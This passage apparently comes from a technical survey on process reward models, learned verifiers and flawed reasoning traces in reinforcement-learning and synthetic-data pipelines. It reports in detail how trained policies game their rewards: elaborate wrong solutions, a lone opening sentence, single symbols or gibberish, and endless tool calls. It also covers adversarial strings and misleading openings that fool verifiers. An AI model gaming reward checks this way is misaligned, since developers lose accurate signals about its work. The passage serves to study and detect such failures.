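Scoring a trace by its last or lowest-scoring step removes the incentive to pad it with extra steps. Policies can still learn to raise the score without solving more problems, and what they learn to write depends on which kinds of text the PRM overrates.

### Two PRMs and two ways to fail

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. PRM scores were the only reward. In one run the scores came from Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates the chance of eventual success, so each trace's reward was the score of its last step. In the other they came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is meant to find the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score.

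With the Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is the maximum possible. The PURE runs of Cheng and colleagues ended similarly, with the policy outputting "Thank you." or nothing.

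GRPO cannot leave this state. Once every trace in a group is identical, every reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and the reward no longer changes the policy.

### What the rephrasing test measures

The Skywork run could in principle have produced better reasoning that still didn't reach the right answers. To check, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on. They tried to keep the mathematics the same, then scored the solutions again.

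| Solutions | Mean score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style and the remaining 57% to content.

The calculation assumes that rephrasing an ordinary solution would barely change the PRM's score. This has some support, because rephrasing ProcessBench solutions lowered the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. However, this run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions would have shown whether the assumption holds for the smaller PRM, but Tiwari and colleagues don't report that control. If rephrasing any solution lowered the smaller PRM's score by 0.05, the share due to style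 would drop from 43% to 30%.

It is also hard to rephrase a convoluted wrong solution without changing its content. A rewriter might drop a redundant line or correct a mistake. The reward here is the score of the last step, so a small change near the end could alter it.

The 43% could equally be too low, because rephrasing preserves the number of steps, the choice of method and the overall layout, and a PRM may overrate any of these. The 57% labelled "content" is therefore whatever survived rewording, and may not reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems was near zero, which gives little reason to think the reasoning improved.

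### A weak policy on very hard problems

AIME problems are far beyond a model of this size, and training can reinforce only what the policy already produces occasionally. A perfect answer checker would have given nearly every trace a reward of 0, so accuracy might have stayed flat with that reward too. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with an answer checker, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence against the PRM.

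The reward is much better evidence of a PRM failure. The Skywork PRM gave an average reward of more than 0.8 to traces of which at least 96% were wrong, which is a failure however weak the policy is. But thirty problems and one reported run per PRM are little evidence of how often this would happen.

Gupta and Joshi list a run that avoids the main weakness, because the policy had plenty of correct traces to reinforce. When they trained this 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PRM scores as its outcome reward, its accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

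### Why resistance to direct attack did not help

Tiwari and colleagues had also attacked both PRMs with strings of tokens optimised to raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. These strings consisted largely of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". A string of the same length lowered the Qwen PRM's average from 0.287 to 0.245. Although the Qwen PRM resisted this attack much better, the policy trained with it reached a perfect reward sooner and ended with lower accuracy.

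The attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, so the wrong step remained and, under the minimum rule, could still hold the score down. A policy can leave out all the steps, including the wrong one. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen PRM's resistance to the minimum rule, but the same rule gave an empty opening such a high reward. A developer could have found this problem before training by scoring solutions cut off after their first sentence.

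### An agent that kept looking and did not finish

Software agents are a different case because their steps are actions, some of which are useful. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent had to choose clips, order them, trim them, or finish the sound and transitions (a task called Fine Cut). It had up to 100 turns, and in each one it could inspect frames, run commands or write files.

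An outcome reward scored the finished edit. A second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward by giving each turn +1, 0 or −1, averaged over three judgements. The advantage for turn t was

outcome advantage + λ × process advantage of turn t

The process advantage compares a turn's score with the scores that other attempts at the same task received at the same turn. These scores are not summed over the run, so adding a turn does not give earlier turns more credit. Even so, with λ fixed at 0.5, the runs became almost twice as long as with the outcome reward alone.

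| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per run | Runs cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| With process reward, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| With process reward, faded out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

The agent trained with a fixed weight made about three times as many tool calls as the one trained on outcomes alone (165.8 per run against 52.2). It kept gathering evidence and often hit a limit before committing to a result. On the clip-selection task, it scored 0.482, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about what an agent would get by selecting every clip. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell.

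Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspecting and checking helped early on, and that continued training led the agent to overdo both. The judge's instructions make this plausible, because a turn earned +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a substantive edit, but 0 for routine file operations. Another look at the footage could therefore earn more than saving the finished file. The instructions penalised repetition only if the agent issued the identical command three turns in a row with matching output, so a slightly different command escaped the penalty.

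Their remedy was to fade the process reward out. The weight stayed at 0.5 up to update 20 and then followed

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update, until it reached zero at update 30. The faded run started from the fixed-weight run's own checkpoint at update 20, so the two had the same history up to that point. This is good evidence that most of the damage came from keeping the process reward too long.

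The benefit of the early process reward is less certain. On the three shorter kinds of task, the faded run did about as well as outcome-only training (0.568 against 0.559 on average). Nearly all of its advantage came from Fine Cut, where a single attempt mixes good and bad decisions. The process judge rated 16.7% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as good and 35.8% as bad, compared with 55.3% and 8.7% in clip selection. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so adding turn-by-turn scores can help most when good and bad turns are mixed.

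Fine Cut had only 26 test tasks, and its scores came entirely from another Gemini model, which may share some of the process judge's preferences. Zhao and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, and they chose when to fade the reward after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Someone with a new task would not know in advance when to fade it. Fading did not remove the habit completely, since the agent trained that way still hit a limit about twenty times as often as the one trained on outcomes alone.

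### Is a verifier that writes its reasoning easier to fool?

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with discriminative ones. Both kinds receive a trusted answer and decide whether the policy's final answer matches it, so neither is a PRM.

Huang and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on competition mathematics. A rule-based checker graded the answers first, and a model then rechecked those the checker had rejected. With an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the second checker, the policy's best average over six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned the same reasoning model for verification, which raised its precision on a fixed set of answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

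The more accurate verifier was worse as a reward. After about 450 training iterations, its rewards rose sharply above those of GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as a reference judge. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long stretch of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Training eventually collapsed, and even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6.

Huang and colleagues tested other verifiers for the same weakness by attaching 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The table gives the share of attempts that fooled the verifier for two of these kinds, a misleading opening (such as a statement that the answer is correct) and an empty symbol.

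| Verifier | Type | Misleading opening | Empty symbol | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 1.5B | generative | 21.7% | 23.6% | no hacking seen |
| The same model, fine-tuned | generative | 35.0% | 29.5% | hacked |
| xVerify-3B | discriminative | 0.2% | 0.2% | no hacking seen |

In the run with xVerify-3B, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend discriminative verifiers. They argue that a generative verifier is more open to attack, because a deceptive answer can steer the verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict.

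The paper's results show that format alone doesn't determine how easily a verifier is fooled. Qwen2.5-72B is generative, yet the deceptive answers fooled it only 1.2% of the time on average. The training comparison also uses only one discriminative verifier, which differs from the hacked one in size and training data as well as type.

The advice is even less reliable for PRMs, because the Skywork and Qwen PRMs that failed in the AIME runs are also discriminative. xVerify has a much narrower task: it is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether another answer matches. An empty opening fails that comparison, but it contains no error for a PRM to mark as a wrong step.

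In the first row of the table, the ordinary reasoning model accepted a lone symbol as correct almost a quarter of the time, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. If so, a stronger policy might still exploit a verifier that this one did not.

### DeepSeek's case against PRMs

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its best-known reasoning model and gave them up. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it gives three reasons:

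1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
3. A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional resources.

DeepSeek adds that its failure with a PRM does not prove the approach unworkable. Its account includes no measurements, so outsiders cannot judge how the PRM failed or how hard the team tried to save it. DeepSeek illustrates only one case of reward hacking, which involved a reward model that scored helpfulness rather than reasoning steps. As training raised the scores this model gave, the policy got worse at competitive programming.

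Other evidence supports the first two reasons. Policies have avoided step scores by merging their steps, and automatic labels contain many errors. "Inevitably" overstates the evidence, though it fairly describes long training against a fixed PRM with no answer check. Every PRM-only run with PURE ended in hacking. But runs that used CRM, the model that predicts where a trace will go wrong, improved without answer checks, and the video agent got its best results when the process reward stopped early.

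DeepSeek itself published the strongest reply ten months later. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a learned verifier as the reward for writing mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. The verifier reads a whole proof, lists its problems and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. An empty opening should score 0 because it is not a complete proof, whereas taking the minimum over step scores does not require the proof to be complete.

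Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier trained on their scores. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving the right score for invented reasons. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the problems the verifier lists exist and justify its score. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

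The proof-writing model also has to assess its own work. If its output follows the required format, its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The second term is high only if the model predicts the verifier's score and gives sound reasons. When the verifier catches a fatal flaw in a proof, an honest and well-argued self-assessment earns 0.24, while a claim that the proof is perfect earns 0. But if the verifier misses the flaw, the same claim can earn the full reward of 1. The formula encourages honesty about errors the verifier can find, so its effect depends on how many the verifier finds.

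Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier as the proofs improved. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and a meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the problems the verifier reported. A proof with enough confirmed problems got the lowest score the verifier had given it, and a proof with none got a 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. However, if every analysis misses an error, the proof gets a 1, which trains the next verifier to accept that error.

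The results suggest that such errors were not dominant. Human experts graded the final proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Selection pressure was heavy, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each, and up to 16 rounds of revision. If the verifier had had an easily exploited flaw, this search would probably have selected convincing but wrong proofs, and the experts would have seen them.

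This answers DeepSeek's third reason, reward hacking, better than its first, the difficulty of defining a step. Shao and colleagues never had to define a step, because their verifier scores whole proofs. They also did the retraining that DeepSeek had objected to. They report no run with a frozen verifier, so it isn't clear whether the retraining, the meta-verifier or the demand for completeness did most to prevent hacking.

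### Ornament, evasion and overuse

The behaviours that policies learned in these runs fall into three broad kinds, and each calls for a different check.

| Behaviour | What the policy does | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornament | Writes in a manner that the verifier overrates | Elaborate wrong solutions in the Skywork run | Rephrase the traces and score them again |
| Evasion | Leaves out work that could lower the score | The single opening sentence in the Qwen run | Count the traces that reach an answer |
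| Overuse | Repeats a useful action after it has stopped helping | Endless inspection by the video agent | Track completed tasks alongside the process reward |

Evasion is the easiest kind to spot, since a glance at the traces is enough. It also isn't specific to PRMs. Gupta and Joshi describe a case of training against a model judge where 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs, and another case where 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The gibberish that fooled the fine-tuned verifier doesn't fit any of the three kinds well, because it has neither the style of a good solution nor any useful action.

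The padding that models add to their reasoning can be simpler than elaborate mathematics. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026) describes chart-reading models that earned part of their reward for longer reasoning. Some smaller models met the length target with filler, and training could collapse without recovering. The developers responded by giving no reward to any output with more than five consecutive line breaks. They also gave partial credit for passing each of several length thresholds, which encouraged the models to lengthen their output gradually.

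Overuse is the hardest to judge because the same action is good in moderation. It can also arise when the action isn't rewarded. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, lists excessive tool calls among the failures of a search agent trained without rewards for behaviour. When a model hacked a reward with several parts, Verma made the reward conditional on a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi used a related but simpler rule, consulting the PRM only when every trace in a group had failed, and report that this avoided hacking.

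Some of these behaviours are visible before training starts. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a method in which a teacher model scores a student's responses token by token. The researchers sorted the untrained student's responses into ten groups by the advantage the teacher gave them, then measured correctness, length and repetition in each group. In the setting where the student later collapsed, the teacher gave a high advantage to a few degenerate responses, and training made them common. Excluding such responses from training let the student recover, and starting from a cleaner student prevented the collapse.

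## How do flawed traces get into training data, and how common are they?

Reward hacking during a training run is usually easy to detect, because accuracy falls while the reward rises. Flawed traces in a dataset are harder to spot, since each one has passed a filter and most have the right final answer. Human annotators who checked traces with right answers found unsound reasoning in about 14% of them on an easier mathematics benchmark and in over half on a harder one.

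### From a problem to a training example

A pipeline for synthetic supervision usually has six stages:

1. Collect problems, with trusted answers where they exist.
2. Sample many traces per problem from one or more models.
3. Score each trace by checking its final answer, running a PRM over its steps, or both.
4. Keep every trace above a threshold, or rank the traces for each problem and keep the best.
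5. Remove duplicates, along with any problems that also appear in test sets.
6. Write the training examples. For fine-tuning, an example is a problem with one accepted trace. For preference training, it is a problem with a better and a worse trace.

Only the scoring stage checks whether a trace is right, and it may check only the final answer. The false "subtract 5" rule from the price problem gives the right answer for a price of 80 with changes of 25%, 125 with 20%, and 500 with 10%. An answer check keeps the traces that use the rule in these cases and discards most of the others, so every example of the rule in a student model's training data would end in a correct answer. Removing duplicates doesn't filter out the surviving traces, because they contain different numbers.

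Selection can also change the mix of problems. Li and colleagues note that DAPO, a reinforcement-learning recipe, drops problems on which the policy's samples are all right or all wrong. These problems provide no contrast between right and wrong samples to learn from. Preference pairs likewise need one accepted and one rejected trace. Both rules remove the easiest problems, where most traces are probably sound.

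### What two pipelines check

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard pipeline for building preference pairs and proposes a more efficient one. In each round, the standard pipeline samples up to 16 traces for each of 40,000 mathematics questions. A verifier accepts or rejects each trace by comparing its final answer with a trusted one. The pipeline then pairs accepted traces with rejected ones and trains the policy on the pairs. It runs for four rounds.

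The verifier checks the final answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. One problem is to find 1/b, where b is the decimal part of √2. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B computes 2.42, then produces strings of unrelated words, and ends with "The final answer is: 2.414". That matches the reference answer, √2 + 1, to three decimal places, and Rao and colleagues list the trace among those that passed.

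The PACE pipeline samples only two traces per question. If one is right and the other wrong, they form a pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the policy a failed attempt and the correct answer, and the policy writes a corrected solution. A model given the answer can easily invent steps that lead to it, so PACE removes the final answer from the corrected solution and asks the policy to complete it again. It keeps the solution only if the policy reaches the same answer.

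This tests whether the steps lead the policy to the answer, which is a weaker requirement than that the steps be true. If "75" is removed from the trace that computes 80 − 5, the policy will probably write 75 again. Rao and colleagues show a real case in which a corrected solution should use the absolute value of 2 − i but has −1 + 2i instead. Both numbers have an absolute value of √5, so the error passed the test.

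Gazal-R1, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, learned from fine-tuning examples instead of pairs. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote 107,033 clinical cases with reasoning for its training (Adly, Samy and Fawzy, 2025). The prompts fixed the order of the reasoning, for example symptoms, then physical findings, then tests. Each trace needed at least eight steps of at most ten words each. These rules govern form, so a false step such as "A fall of 25% cancels a rise of 25%" would still satisfy the length limit.

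Fawzy, a physician, led the medical validation of the generated responses. At one minute per trace, reading the whole dataset would take one person about 45 working weeks. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options earns the reward for a correct answer a quarter of the time, and Adly and colleagues acknowledge that this format can reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

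### Ten million traces

Suppose a pipeline samples 10 million traces, of which 30% are sound, and its verifier accepts 90% of the sound ones. How many flawed traces enter the training data then depends on the verifier's false-positive rate. The table compares a rate of 10% with one of 50%, which might arise once the generator has adapted to the verifier.

| | 10% false positives | 50% false positives |
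|---|---|---|
| Sound traces kept | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| Flawed traces kept | 0.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Total kept | 3.4 million | 6.2 million |
| Flawed share | 21% | 56% |

Sampling another 10 million traces would leave both shares unchanged, for the same reason that Agrawal and colleagues found a ceiling on best-of-N selection.

You can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the generator improved or the false-positive rate rose. A dashboard would show the second pipeline accepting 62% of its traces, up from 34% in the first. If the generator had improved so that 65% of its traces were sound, and the false-positive rate had stayed at 10%, the pipeline would also have kept 6.2 million traces, but only 6% of them would have been flawed.

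A human audit of 300 randomly chosen traces can easily distinguish a flaw rate of 6% from one of 56%, provided the auditors recognise the flaws. The size of the dataset matters more when one specific error recurs. If a false rule appears in one kept trace in a thousand, the smaller dataset contains 3,400 examples of it, but an audit of 300 traces has only a 26% chance of including any, and a single example would look like an isolated slip.

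A single verifier that scores a whole dataset is likely to repeat the same mistakes throughout it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) gives an example from code, where weak test suites passed wrong programs. In 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups of attempts at the same task in which at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so training on those groups could reinforce only wrong code. Most of these errors were at least as common before training as afterwards, so in this case the policy had mostly not learned new ways to fool the tests.

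### What more attempts bring in

High throughput also allows more attempts at each problem. If a policy cannot solve a problem soundly but each flawed trace has an independent 10% chance of passing, 64 attempts will almost certainly add at least one false solution to the dataset.

Rao and colleagues turn this into a general result about problems on which only one attempt in N passes. Let ε be the verifier's false-positive rate, and suppose it accepts every sound trace. If 1/N is taken as the true pass rate, their formulas reduce to

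chance that the accepted trace is flawed = ε(N − 1) / (1 − ε), up to a maximum of 1

With ε = 0.1, the risk is 11% for N = 2, 33% for N = 4 and 78% for N = 8. One success in eight attempts is weak evidence about the true pass rate, so the exact figures are unreliable, but Rao and colleagues prove that the risk still rises with N when the calculation allows for that uncertainty.

To test the prediction, researchers sampled up to eight traces per problem from Qwen3-8B and grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected trace. Three mathematicians with PhDs then read 100 accepted traces from each group, without knowing which group a trace came from. Two language models judged larger samples.

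| Attempts needed | Flawed, human readers | Flawed, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Flawed, Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 traces per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. These rates exclude problems where the first two attempts both passed. Flaws are probably rarer on those problems. The verifier checked only answers, so the table doesn't show a PRM's false-positive rate.

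### "Miracle Steps"

How does a model get the right answer from wrong reasoning so often? Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers only. Human annotators judged 152 of its 403 right-answer traces to be flawed, or 38%. The flaws fell into six types:

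| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
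| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, when only the size of x matters | 15 |

The trace that computes 80 − 5 = 75 would count as a numerical coincidence. The largest category is the most debatable, since many teachers would accept a solution that divides by x without first checking that x is nonzero, if x turns out to be 2. Part of the variation between studies therefore comes from how strict the graders were.

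The share of flawed traces also varies with problem difficulty. Across this model and a second one that Mang and colleagues trained, the annotators found flaws in 14% of traces that reached the right answer on MATH500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench.

A trace can reach the right answer without its written steps having produced it. Miracle steps suggest that this may happen because the model knows the answer before it writes the working. To test this, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. They think memorisation from earlier training is a likely contributor, but note that the evidence is only a correlation.

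### A rubric against a PRM

Mang and colleagues then built a scorer that compares a whole trace with a marking scheme specific to the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the scheme, which awards up to 10 points for steps such as checking constraints and linking each conclusion to what came before. Gemini also marks sample solutions, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict those marks.

Mang and colleagues tested how well this *rubric reward model* detects flawed traces. Its F1 score was 0.693, compared with 0.381 for ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter PRM, and 0.549 for a general language model given a description of the six types. The comparison includes only one PRM, and the rubric model had the advantage of a marking scheme for each problem and training on a much stronger model's marks. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the stronger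 model. Even with a rubric, 17.6% of the traces that received full marks were flawed.

They next trained Qwen3-4B on about 9,000 problems, once with the answer reward and once with the rubric model's score. The main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. On AIME 2024, the model scored 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. By the usual standard, which checks only the answer, it scored 57.9% and 83.9%.

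With so many attempts, the judge has many chances to accept a flawed trace by mistake. In the human check, Gemini accepted 9 of 304 flawed traces, or 3%. If a policy reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 50 times on one problem, and the judge's errors are independent, Gemini has a 78% chance of accepting at least one of those traces. These errors could inflate the figures for both models.

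Mang and colleagues also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. That count excludes flawed traces that Gemini had given full marks, which a policy trained on the rubric would be most likely to learn. Human labels show a smaller change: the flawed share of right-answer traces was 38% with the answer reward and 33% with the rubric reward, a difference that could be chance. Sound traces showed a clearer gain, rising from 251 to 304.

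Gemini overestimated the share of flawed traces, putting it at 45% against the human annotators' 35%. Mang and colleagues write that it makes very few spurious accusations, but the annotators considered 93 of the 388 traces it flagged to be sound. Both judge models in the audit by Rao and colleagues underestimated the flawed share, so a rate measured by a single model judge could be off in either direction.

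### Rates in data that a PRM has selected

All the rates so far are for traces that passed an answer check. The closest measurement for traces that a PRM has also selected comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PROF filter. For each problem, PROF samples more traces than it needs and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. It ranks the right-answer traces by average step score, penalising those with only one step or too many, and keeps the best. It also keeps some wrong-answer traces, chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores, to make the training batch as balanced as possible.

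One trace in their training data shows why the PRM is needed. The problem has four coins weighing 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of them counterfeit, and asks for the fewest weighings needed to find the counterfeit. The trace first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. These would not balance even if all four coins were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unsupported, but the final answer of 2 is correct.

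Ye and colleagues used Claude to check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the traces with correct answers. Using PROF to discard the lower-scoring half of the correct-answer traces removed 65.88% of the flawed ones.

Discarding half the traces at random would have removed 50% of the flawed ones, so the PRM accounts for only part of the 65.88% that PROF removed. Of 1,000 right-answer traces, about 263 would be flawed. PROF would keep 500 traces, including 90 flawed ones, so the flawed share would fall from 26% to 18%. It would also discard about 327 of the 737 sound traces. A sound trace would therefore be about 1.6 times as likely to be kept as a flawed one, which is the ratio t/a in the acceptance formula.

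A rough check with other data gives a similar result. On average across the four problem sets in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the error in 53.9% of the flawed positives that Zhang and colleagues isolated, and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM did so in 27.8%. The Qwen PRM also passed about 89% of sound solutions. If it filtered the mixture that Ye and colleagues started with at these rates, about 16% of the traces it kept would be flawed. This is only an estimate, because it combines different sets of problems and a PRM can reject a flawed trace without finding the right step.

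Using the PRM earlier, to guide the search for a solution, doesn't eliminate flawed positives either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, used the Skywork PRM to choose steps in two kinds of tree search on 100 MATH problems. Human annotators then read the selected solutions. At every search size, some solutions with right answers had flawed reasoning. The annotators ignored minor errors that did not affect the answer, so strict grading does not explain this result.

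These measurements used generators that had not trained against the PRM, so they are closer to the table's 10% column than to its 50% column. Ye and colleagues provide some evidence about what happens after training. Claude checked right-answer traces on test problems and found flaws in 6% of those from a policy trained with PROF and 8% of those from a policy trained on answers alone. These figures are not directly comparable with the 26.28%, which came from a different sample, but they show no sign that the PROF policy had learned to produce flawed traces that pass the filter.

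PROF also improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 51.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for answer checks alone. When Ye and colleagues added the PRM's average step score directly to the reward, accuracy fell to 47.3%, and the policy produced increasingly long and repetitive traces. With Llama-3.2-3B, using the PRM directly lowered accuracy from 23.6% to 15.7%, while the PROF variant that keeps wrong answers at random raised it to 25.4%. As a filter, the PRM only selected among traces that the answer checker had already marked right or wrong, so a wrong answer could not get a positive reward through a high step score.

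## What do flawed traces do to the models trained on them?

A student model that imitates traces with wrong steps often loses only a few points of final-answer accuracy. It loses more when the flaws are systematic, and far more when reinforcement learning follows and one of the flaws is a way to earn reward without solving the problem. Most of the experiments check only the student's answers, so they are little evidence of whether its reasoning has become less sound.

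### Imitating damaged traces

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces with correct answers. They then damaged the traces in different ways and trained the same starting model on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
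| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| The same number with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Training on traces with wrong answers worked almost as well as training on correct ones. The gap was 3.2 points, most of it from AIME24, where the two models differ by three problems out of 30. Presumably, the starting model could already do much of the mathematics, and the traces mainly taught it to write long solutions with checks and fresh attempts. In the same work, updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters gave similar gains to updating all of them, which fits this explanation.

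Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than its content, but the difference depends on how much of the trace is altered. Shuffling, deleting or inserting only a third of the steps left accuracy between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits. The results for heavy structural damage are still relevant to PRMs, because some PRMs overrate restated and reordered steps. However, those edits were much milder than the heavy damage Li and colleagues tested, so how much they would harm a student model is unknown.

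The closest experiment on natural failures is in *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a pipeline for software agents. A strong model attempted command-line tasks, and a separate agent wrote tests for each task. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B either on all the attempts or only on those that passed every test.

On tasks within one software project, 28% of the attempts had failed, and removing them changed the student's benchmark score from 56.0% to 56.4%. On harder tasks that spanned two projects, half had failed, and removing them raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4%. Each score is an average of six runs with a spread of 2 to 3 points, so even the larger gain could be due to chance. The student scored 46.2% before fine-tuning, so training on a dataset in which half the attempts had failed still raised its score by 7 points.

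### Traces from the wrong problem

The most extreme evidence that flawed traces do limited harm comes from mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of how the A* search algorithm explored it, and a correct path. For a second dataset, they shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze.

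The model trained on swapped traces solved 83.3% of its test mazes, compared with 79.9% for matching traces and 10.0% for no traces. On a second type of maze, with randomly placed walls, the solve rate was 89.1% with swapped traces and 56.2% with matching ones. A program replayed the traces that the models wrote, and none from the models trained on swapped traces were valid.

*State over Tokens* (2025) offers one way to understand such results. A language model writes one token at a time and can carry information forward in the tokens it has already written. Those tokens may therefore store information for a computation, whatever they appear to mean in English. The proposal is conceptual, and the maze results do not show what, if anything, the models stored.

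Swapping only a small share of the traces lowered accuracy in a test with 50,000 mazes, and accuracy recovered only as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Datasets selected by a PRM are mixtures, with perhaps a fifth of the traces flawed, so the drop in accuracy is more relevant to them than the recovery. The comparison is loose, though, because a trace with one unsound step resembles a sound trace much more than a trace from another maze does.

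### Accuracy can rise while the reasoning gets worse

The maze models also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. For the model trained on matching traces from mazes with random walls, accuracy on the other maze type rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 89.0% to 52.1%. The model trained on that other type kept nearly all its traces valid, so reinforcement learning does not always reduce trace validity.

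The validity check is strict, since one illegal operation fails a trace that may be thousands of tokens long. Even so, a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the change. Uesato and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and reasoning in school mathematics.

This does no harm if the user only wants a path through a maze, but it does serious harm if people read the steps to check the answer, if the task is a proof, or if the student's traces will become training data for another model.

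### One cheat in eighty traces

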